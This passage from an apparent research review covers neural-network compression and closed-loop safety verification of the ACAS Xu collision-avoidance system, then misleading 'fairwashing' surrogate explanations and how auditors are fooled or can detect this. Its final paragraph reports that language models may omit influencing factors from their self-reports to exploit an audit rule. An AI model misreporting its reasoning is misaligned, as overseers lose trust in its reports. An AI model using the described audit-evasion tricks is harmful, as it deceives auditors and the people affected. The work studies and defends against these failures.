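Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees, but trees smaller than 100 MB gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. An exact tree can be impractically large for such systems. Ashok and colleagues' tree for another aircraft controller had 913,857 nodes. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size, and disagreed with the table in only 2.02% of states, or about 2.4 million.

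The network has to reproduce both the scores and the best advisory, because ACAS Xu averages scores over several possible positions when its sensors are uncertain and combines scores when there are several intruders. The best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order.

Suppose the table gives a weak left turn −10 and a strong left turn −11. One network predicts −9.2 and −11.6, and another predicts −10.8 and −10.4. Both are off by 0.8 and 0.6, so each has a total squared error of 1, but only the second scores the strong turn higher and would therefore select the wrong turn.

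The researchers therefore used an asymmetric loss, which penalises a network more for underrating the best advisory or overrating any other. In the version that Julian and Kochenderfer used in 2019, the penalty for an error e in a harmless direction is e². The penalty is 40(e² + |e|) for overrating a wrong advisory and 160(e² + |e|) for underrating the best one. The last penalty is four times as large as the one for overrating because there are four wrong advisories for each best one. The first network in the example still has a loss of 1, while the second has a loss of about 269.

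The network kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories when trained with ordinary squared error, and 90–94% with the asymmetric loss. Even with the asymmetric loss, it changed 6–10% of them, several times the overall error rate of 2.02%, so errors were more common in states where the table advised a turn. Some of these changes may be harmless, such as a strong turn instead of a weak one, but a change to "clear of conflict" is a miss. The overall error rate is also too high for the H·ε bound to be useful, since 60 seconds at 2.02% gives a bound of 1.2 on a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

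### Average safety in simulation

In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the network had about 127 near collisions per million encounters and the table had 155. A near collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The network also gave fewer alerts and reversed its advice less often, but it took 50 times as long to compute an advisory.

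To make ACAS Xu faster, Julian and colleagues replaced its table with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine ranges of time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. In 10 million encounters, they also compared the networks with an updated table designed to interrupt its alerts less often.

| System | Near collisions per million | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
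|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 147.2 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| Small networks, first version | 184.6 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| With one penalty handled separately | 156.4 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| Final version | 145.1 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first version of the network had 25% more near collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty that keeps the system from ending an alert too early. The penalty lowers the score of "clear of conflict" by at least 15 points in a band of states with sharp edges, which a network reproduces poorly because it is a continuous function. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the network's output with a short formula.

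Another cause was the asymmetric loss. The operational system adjusts the scores in flight, for example to keep a strong turn from ending too soon. The loss widens the gap between the best advisory's score and the others, so an adjustment that changed the table's advice often left the network's advice unchanged. A surrogate can therefore match the original's decisions but respond differently to the same adjustment. Training on the adjusted decisions largely solved this.

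The final networks had 1,451 near collisions in 10 million encounters, compared with 1,472 for the table. Counts of this size vary by about 40 through chance, so the two systems were about equally safe on average. Julian and colleagues point out that the networks' scores vary smoothly between grid points, while the table uses the scores of the nearest point. The networks may therefore be better than the table in some cases where the two disagree.

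### Searching backwards from a collision

Much of the verification research on ACAS Xu networks checks single outputs. A typical property is that the network must output a turn command if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. But a series of turns that each look reasonable can still end in a collision, so proving safety requires checking the closed loop.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for a widely used set of 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. They made favourable assumptions: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft obeys every advisory immediately. Encounters start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. The search has five steps:

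1. Divide all possible near collisions into small sets by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are in level flight or converging in altitude. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The turn rate is fixed during that second, so this calculation is exact.
3. Round the possible earlier states to a grid, at first with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Run the network on each rounded state and keep those where it gives the advisory that leads towards the collision.
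4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no earlier states remain or a chain reaches the starting distance.
5. If a chain reaches the starting distance, replay the encounter from there with the real network and no rounding. If the aircraft avoid each other, halve one of the grid steps and search again.

If no chain reaches the starting distance, the rounded system is safe. Bak and Tran also prove that repeated refinement eventually produces either a proof for the rounded system or a near collision with the real networks. Each second of motion is reversible, so if a small region of starting states leads to a near collision through the same advisories, the end states also fill a small region. Once the grid is fine enough, one of the sets from step 1 lies entirely inside that region, and its replay must end in a near collision.

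The method only requires running the networks, so their size and internal structure matter little. But the number of grid states grows quickly with the number of inputs, which makes the method unsuitable for text or image classifiers.

### Near collisions with the real networks

The search usually found a near collision with the real networks in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four in detail.

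| Encounter | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder approaches from the front left | 140 | 1,113 | Ordered right turns as soon as it came into range |
| Intruder approaches from behind | 114 | 1,100 | Turned the aircraft into its path |
| Altitudes converge | 964 | 1,198 | Kept ordering right turns until the end |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | Switched from a weak left to a strong right turn |

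In the second encounter, the aircraft had already cleared the intruder's path. If it had flown straight, the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. Instead, the networks issued right-turn advisories for nearly a minute, which brought the two aircraft within 254 feet of each other.

This failure came from an unnecessary alert, so a surrogate with no misses in the earlier sense could still be unsafe here. Stopping a chemical plant is a safe response to a false alarm, but an aircraft has no action that is safe in every situation. The surrogate has to choose correctly both when to advise a turn and which turn to advise.

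In the first encounter, the aircraft were already on course for a near collision. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range would let the system turn earlier. But under their equations of motion, weak left turns starting at the same moment would have kept the aircraft about 2,600 feet apart. The limited range made the problem harder, but the choice of turn direction also contributed.

Most of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety when the aircraft using the system flew faster. They succeeded for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or about 680 to 820 miles per hour. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million sets. When they lowered the speed range to 950–1,000 feet per second, they found the encounter with converging altitudes, which ended with the two aircraft 498.5 feet apart, just close enough to count as a near collision.

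The proof applies to the rounded system, and the real networks could behave differently between grid points. To benefit from the proof, engineers would have to install the rounding along with the networks.

### What random simulation would have missed

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for level flight and another 100 for converging altitudes, under the same favourable assumptions.

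| | Level flight | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Average near collisions per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a random failure | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft in a failure found by the search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

A batch of 1.5 million random runs with converging altitudes would usually have found no failures. In level flight, it would have found some, but the slowest intruder in any random level-flight failure flew at 928 feet per second, while the search found a failure with an intruder at 390. An engineer who relied on the random runs might have wrongly concluded that only very fast intruders were dangerous.

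The search doesn't measure how often failures occur, and the random runs sample all speeds and angles equally, although they aren't equally common in real traffic. The failure rate also depends heavily on how the intruder is assumed to move. For random encounters in level flight, *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) reports about 8 collisions per million when the intruder flew straight, but about 410 to 600 per million when it turned at a constant rate.

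### Whether compression caused the failures

Bak and Tran searched only the networks for failures, so their results don't show whether the table would have failed in the same encounters. Replaying each encounter with the table would answer this. If the table kept the aircraft apart, the compression caused that failure; otherwise, the networks may have reproduced the table's mistake.

There is good reason to doubt the table in some cases. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, it had slightly more near collisions than the final networks, although sensor noise or an intruder's manoeuvres may have caused some of them. A separate check of ACAS Xa also found problems in an uncompressed table. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues calculated the intruder positions for which each advisory is safe, proved the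 calculation correct, and compared it with the table's advice at 649 billion grid points. With an assumed pilot delay of three seconds, the table's advice was not provably safe at 2.3% of the points, even though another advisory was.

Many of these cases may be harmless, because the check assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS Xa can correct its advice a second later. But some of the advice appeared to create danger. In one example, a climbing pilot would have crossed a descending intruder's altitude in time, but the table advised the pilot not to climb, which led to a near collision about 20 seconds later. A perfect copy of the table would have given the same advice. Jeannin and colleagues traced the bad advice mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the designers then began to improve.

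Compression seems more likely to have caused the problem in the encounter with the slow intruder. The networks' advice changed from a left turn to a right turn when the measured direction to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers mean "directly behind", so the advice should not depend on which one the system receives. A table can store the same scores for both, but a network has to learn to treat two inputs at opposite ends of its range as the same. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the near collision. Christensen and colleagues suspect that it also causes errors in their horizontal networks and suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which don't jump.

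Simplified systems don't settle the question either. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues checked networks for a simplified vertical system. They divided the potentially dangerous situations into 42,032 small regions and found unsafe advice in 3,957 of them (9.4%), even though a safer advisory was available. This figure can't be compared with the 2.3% for ACAS Xa, because it counts regions with at least one failure, while the ACAS Xa figure counts individual grid points.

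These results all concern early prototypes, not the system that aircraft would carry. The failures that Bak and Tran found show what can go wrong in compression, but they don't establish that a current version of ACAS Xu is unsafe.

### Retraining and extra rules

Julian and Kochenderfer's closed-loop proofs cover two simplified open-source systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. For HorizontalCAS, they fixed the speeds at 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder, and assumed exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight. Under these assumptions, they proved that the two aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof failed when the turn rates deviated slightly. To fix this, they lowered the penalty for alerts, computed a new table and trained new networks. The new system tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but gave more alerts.

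In VerticalCAS, if the pilot reacted three seconds late, the networks could keep reversing their advice until the aircraft nearly collided. A rule against reversing more than once restored the safety proof.

These repairs changed the system's behaviour instead of making the networks more faithful to the original tables. The VerticalCAS networks agreed with their table only 94.9% of the time, compared with 98% for the large ACAS Xu network, but were still provably safe within certain limits on acceleration. The systems and assumptions differ too much for a direct comparison.

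Rounding the inputs can also reduce the computation a proof needs. The HorizontalCAS analysis took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran proved a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same fixed speeds in 61 seconds on a computer with 128 virtual processors, but their proof did not include the uncertainties in turning that the HorizontalCAS method can handle.

### Keeping the table where the network errs

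Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed a hybrid design for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. The design uses a network for most states and keeps the table's entries wherever the network is wrong. They fixed both speeds and considered only aircraft at the same altitude, leaving three varying inputs. The table's grid then divides the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes.

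For each box, verification software checks whether every advisory the network could give inside the box is one the table also gives there. A fast tool handles the easy boxes, and slower, more precise tools handle the rest. If the check fails, the system stores the table's entries for that box. In flight, a small program checks whether the current state falls in a stored box and runs the network only if it doesn't.

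The networks agreed with the table less often when the intruder was close. At long range, the right answer is nearly always "clear of conflict", while close encounters require choosing between turns. The table's entries therefore matter most when a mistake is most dangerous.

Christensen and colleagues check individual grid points instead of boxes, which is simpler but leaves the states between the points unchecked. Their networks give the right advisory at 99.65% of grid points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. A table of exceptions corrects the rest, so even a poor network can be made exact on the grid, though it needs a longer table. In the vertical system, the exceptions account for 99.4% of the memory.

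Both of these systems are much smaller than the real ones. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of a full-range ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in their version. If the networks still erred on 0.35% of states, that part would need 4.2 million exceptions, which would take up about 55 MB in the compact format they propose, at 13 bytes each. Forty such parts, the number in their horizontal system, would need 2.2 GB, but the flight computer they cite has 512 MB. A hybrid for the full system would therefore need more accurate networks or better compression of the exceptions.

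A hybrid also copies the table's mistakes. Jeannin and colleagues propose correcting these by checking each advisory against the provably safe ones during flight and replacing it when necessary, or by penalising unsafe advisories when computing the table. The in-flight check could also protect a compressed system, because its definition of safety doesn't come from the table. But it would need a separate proof for turns, because the safe regions for ACAS Xa assume that neither aircraft turns.

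### Verification work up to 2026

Closed-loop proofs for ACAS Xu networks have mostly covered narrow cases. *Neural network verification methods for closed-loop acas xu properties* (Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) analysed selected encounters, with only a few hundred feet of uncertainty about the aircraft's positions. In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak proposed eight tests of increasing difficulty. The last varies the intruder's position, heading and speed as well as the aircraft's own speed, and they considered it beyond the verification tools of the time. Bak and Tran had covered that range earlier, but only by rounding the inputs.

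Checks of single outputs have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 tests of ACAS Xu networks with a limit of 116 seconds each. When researchers first ran these tests, some took days and others never finished. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network wrongly reports "clear of conflict" under a chosen distribution of inputs. This probability covers only one advisory, so it would not reveal a sequence of turns that steers the aircraft back into an intruder's path.

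## Misleading surrogates and the people who read them

A company that has to explain a faulty model can deliberately choose a surrogate that hides the fault, whereas nobody intended the ACAS Xu networks to fail. The main experiments on this concern discrimination in models that predict outcomes such as income or re-offending, because researchers can measure discrimination as a single number.

### Choosing the surrogate that looks fair

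In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title word to mean promoting the false impression that a model is fair. In their scenario, people who feel mistreated by a model demand an explanation, and the company trains a simple surrogate on the model's decisions about them. The researchers measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. If a model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 17% of women, the gap is 0.13.

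Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists, in which the first rule that applies decides the case. It looks for lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × gap + λ × number of rules.

Raising β favours lists that look fairer, and raising λ favours shorter ones. The program produced 50 lists for each of 12 settings. The researchers chose the list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the model's gap. The model was a random forest in both tests.

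| Dataset | Prediction | Forest's gap | Rule list's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Earns over $50,000 | 0.13, by gender | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism | Re-offends within two years | 0.17, by race | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An automatic auditing tool that ranks inputs by importance placed gender second for the income forest and last for the rule list. The recidivism result is less convincing because an auditor could reject a surrogate that gets a quarter of the decisions wrong.

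LaundryML can also explain one decision at a time. The researchers examined women whom the forest had classified as low-income, and LaundryML found an explanation with a gap of zero for each of them. This is easier than it sounds, because each explanation only has to agree with the model about one person. A rule that predicts a low income for everyone would qualify.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to four datasets, several kinds of model and four measures of unfairness. The table shows the results for surrogates that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Each surrogate was at most half as unfair as its model.

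| Dataset | People | Models' gap in positive predictions | Surrogates' fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | 0.16–0.17 | Above 92% |
| Bank Marketing | 41,175 | 0.09–0.10 | Above 96% |
| COMPAS (re-offending) | 6,150 | 0.24–0.28 | Above 81% |
| Default Credit | 29,986 | 0.02–0.03 | Above 90% |

The last row matters least, because those models had little unfairness to hide.

The surrogates tailored to one group of complainants did about as well on other people in a separate test set. They also often matched models that they weren't built to explain. In one example, a surrogate for a neural network agreed with it on 95% of the income data and with three other models on 93% to 95%. But this example is weak evidence, because the researchers limited the surrogate's gap to 0.05 among people with low incomes, and the models' own gap on that measure was only 0.06.

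### Why high fidelity leaves a choice

A surrogate can close much of the gap between two groups by changing a few of the model's decisions. Suppose it departs from the model only in the smaller group, which contains at most half of the people. Lowering the gap by 0.072, as the rule list for income did, then requires changing at most 3.6% of all decisions. The list disagreed with the forest on 9.2%, so its simplicity probably caused most of the disagreement. The 2021 results also suggest this, because requiring a surrogate to look fair reduced its fidelity only slightly compared with an unrestricted surrogate of the same kind.

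Researchers call a collection of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(e) measures how badly surrogate e fits the original's decisions and e* is the best surrogate, the set contains every surrogate with

L(e) ≤ (1 + τ) L(e*),

where τ is the tolerance. In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues searched for the range of unfairness among surrogates of similar fidelity. The range was wider for the income data than for COMPAS, which fits their finding that fairwashing was easier there.

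A surrogate can match a model perfectly on a distribution and still rely on different inputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with two inputs that are always equal in the data. The model uses only the second input and the surrogate uses only the first, so their outputs always match on that data. Similarly, temperature and pressure might rise together in every record from a plant. A surrogate decision tree that tests pressure could then match a monitor that tests temperature. If a leak lets the pressure fall while the temperature keeps rising, the monitor stops the process but the tree doesn't.

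None of these studies was meant to make a safety mechanism look better than it is, but their method could be used to do so. Suppose a monitor fails to detect a kind of leak that occurs in one of every 10,000 readings. A tree that copies the monitor and adds a rule for this leak has a fidelity of 99.99%. Measured against the monitor, it has no misses, because the added rule can only produce false alarms. The tree would be a safer replacement for the monitor, but as an explanation it would mislead an inspector into believing that the monitor detects the leak.

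### Looking for signs of manipulation

An auditor can compare the surrogate's errors in different groups. To bring two groups' approval rates closer together, a manipulated surrogate has to approve more people than the model does in one group or fewer in the other. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduces a detector based on this idea, called FRAUD-Detect. For each group, it calculates how often the surrogate approves people the model approves and how often it approves people the model rejects. It raises an alarm if these rates differ too much between the groups. It needs only the two sets of decisions, so the company can keep its model secret.

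An honest surrogate can also understate unfairness. Let T be the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and F the share of the model's rejections that the surrogate approves. If T and F are the same in both groups, then

surrogate's gap = (T − F) × model's gap.

With T = 0.9 and F = 0.05, a gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.17 without any manipulation. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate the problem entirely while the model itself is unfair. An auditor must therefore decide how much difference between groups to tolerate.

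They tested the detector on three datasets, and its measure of difference rose as the surrogates looked fairer. For one kind of tree on COMPAS data, halving the surrogate's gap made the measure four times as large. They also simulated an attacker who knows how the detector works. For a model with a gap of 0.214, the attacker could present a surrogate with no gap if the alarm threshold was 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap that avoided an alarm was 0.107. The paper calls the detector robust, but this surrogate conceals half of the model's gap. A lower threshold would limit the attacker to concealing less of the gap, but it would probably flag more honest surrogates too.

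The auditor also has to know which groups to compare. For a plant monitor, these might be start-up and normal operation, or faults in different sensors. A surrogate could pass all these comparisons and still fail on a combination of conditions that nobody thought to test separately.

Other attacks target the audit itself. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues in which software detects an auditor's queries because they look unlike real data, then answers them with a harmless model. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes earlier work on choosing a sample that looks fair but still resembles the full data.

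A company can also replace the model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness the company can add while keeping every decision the auditor checked. Suppose a model approves half the people in each of two groups of 1,000, and the auditor checks 200 decisions. If the company knows which ones, it can switch to a model that gives the same 200 answers but has a gap of 0.8 between the groups. This is a worst case because it assumes the company can build any model it likes. The same reasoning applies to a surrogate if its publisher knows the test inputs in advance.

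### What law students trusted

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether misleading surrogates persuade people. They used records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail, with 37 facts about each. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

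The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. It consisted of readable rules, so they could show it to some participants. They also built three surrogates that differed in which of these facts they used. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate, chosen at random, along with its fidelity. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

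| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Used | Not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Used | Used | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second surrogate | Not used | Not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third surrogate | Not used | Used | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from a group of only about ten people. The difference between 9.1% and 88% is still very unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't help much.

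The surrogate that revealed the use of race had slightly higher fidelity than the two that hid it. A student who saw only one surrogate couldn't make that comparison, and a fidelity of 98.2% looks reassuring on its own.

In a follow-up, the six remaining students could request different explanations, for example by asking how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that interactive explanations solve the problem, but asking about race does force the software to include race in its answer.

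### Reading a tree and noticing what is missing

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) presents a method that distils game-playing networks into trees or formulas. To study whether people can follow such a tree, the researchers gave fifty participants a tree and four situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man, and asked which action the tree would choose in each. They recorded the answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They present the results as charts and conclude that the method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". But they had no comparison group, so the ratings can't show whether reading the tree changed anyone's trust or whether the trust was justified.

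An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree, regardless of what the network would have done. Participants could therefore score perfectly without learning where the tree and the network disagree. The printed trees also stop at a depth of three for legibility, but the reported fidelity is for the full trees, so anyone who relies on it when reading a printed tree is applying it to a different surrogate.

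The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these have no explicit meaning. A reader can follow every test and still not know whether the tree is reacting to a ghost or a wall. The participants' questions also list values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree starts by testing feature 13, so the participants probably used a different tree.

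In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether 83 participants would notice a fault that an explanation left out. The model in the study predicts that Black men will fail the US bar exam and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, which is worse than always predicting a pass (94.8%).

Participants saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each would pass. One group saw the candidates' profiles and a note about who developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of each candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The additional information was true but did not reveal the rule.

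The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. When the model was wrong, the third group followed it 89.3% of the time and the others 75.3%. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody identified the rule completely, which is unsurprising after only eight predictions, so the effect of the extra detail is the more useful result. The study didn't involve a surrogate, but a publisher who surrounds one with true but irrelevant statistics might get the same effect.

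### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that because explanations of opaque models are unreliable, people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She says readable models are often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as a person's age or number of previous offences. In her best-known example, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system used in US courts.

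Rudin also argues from the Rashomon set that if many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. Having many good models to choose from lets a dishonest company pick a flattering surrogate, but it also makes it more likely that an honest company could find a readable replacement for its opaque model. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

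The bail study supports her, because almost all the students who read the model's own rules rejected it. The bar exam study adds the condition that people must be able to see the model. The model in that study was a single "if" statement, but its simplicity didn't protect the participants, because they never saw it.

One reply is that some tasks have no small, accurate model. The lunar lander was one such task in the distillation experiments, and screening conversations is another. Lakkaraju and Bastani also point out that complex models typically perform better, so people will prefer them in many situations. Rudin's proposal allows opaque models in such cases, since it applies only when a readable model performs as well. The remaining disagreement is about how common these cases are and how hard a developer has to look for a readable model. A failed search is weak evidence that none exists,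 because finding the smallest tree is NP-hard.

Another reply is that a surrogate can help an auditor if its publisher states where it may be wrong. Rudin's objection assumes that readers can't tell which cases an explanation gets wrong. Suppose a tree has 50 leaves and verification software proves that 40 of them match the network on every input that reaches them. A reader can rely on those 40 and treat the other ten as unchecked. An auditor can also use a doubtful rule to design a test of the original model, as Gao and colleagues did with their circuits. This is much less help to a defendant who receives the explanation but has no access to the model.

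### What a publisher could report

A fidelity figure means little without the test distribution. A publisher could state where the test inputs came from, who selected them, and whether they were selected before or after the surrogate was final. An independent tester who draws new inputs after the surrogate is final removes the opportunity that Verma and colleagues describe.

The publisher could also disclose how it chose the surrogate. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rejected loan applicant. The lender tells her that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have succeeded as a man. The lender can justify this choice by looking at the options first and then choosing a definition of the "smallest" change that favours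 it. Hinns and colleagues found that such selection is hard to detect even with full access to the procedure, so they recommend reproducible, standardised procedures over detection. For a surrogate, this could mean fixing the selection rule in advance and publishing how much the equally faithful candidates differ on the property that matters.

The miss rate needs its own test on unsafe cases, and the publisher should state how many cases the test used. Even with no misses in 300 cases, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. If the surrogate is meant to explain the original, the publisher should also report unsafe cases that the surrogate blocks and the original allows, since these make the original look safer than it is.

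A map of disagreements would show where the errors fall. In an invented example, a tree that imitates a plant monitor is tested on 100,000 ordinary readings and on 1,000 simulated faults, all of which the monitor blocks.

| Leaf | Tree's answer | Ordinary readings | Disagreements on them | Simulated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure normal | Allow | 95,000 | 10 | 120 |
| Pressure high, valve open | Allow | 4,000 | 40 | 3 |
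| Pressure high, valve shut | Block | 1,000 | 0 | 877 |

The tree's fidelity on ordinary readings is 99.95%, but it misses 123 of the 1,000 faults. Nearly all the misses are in the first leaf, where the tree looked almost perfect on ordinary readings. The second leaf had looked like the weak one, with disagreements on 1% of its ordinary readings. Hooker and colleagues found that compression does most damage on images that were already hard, which is another reason to map difficult cases separately.

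The last item is a search for the worst case rather than a sample of typical cases. The publisher could report the search method, the worst disagreement found, and whether the search covered every input. In toy Pong, such a search found a losing state that ordinary play had not revealed. If a search runs out of time, an auditor can use a list of the unfinished regions to continue it.

Publishers may still leave out whatever they expect nobody to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines a similar problem with language models that report which factors influenced their answers. If the choice of what to audit depends on the report, a model can gain by omitting a factor. Reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen independently of the report removes that incentive without increasing the total number of checks. The five models tested didn't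 reliably work out the incentive for themselves, but they responded to it when the researchers explained it.
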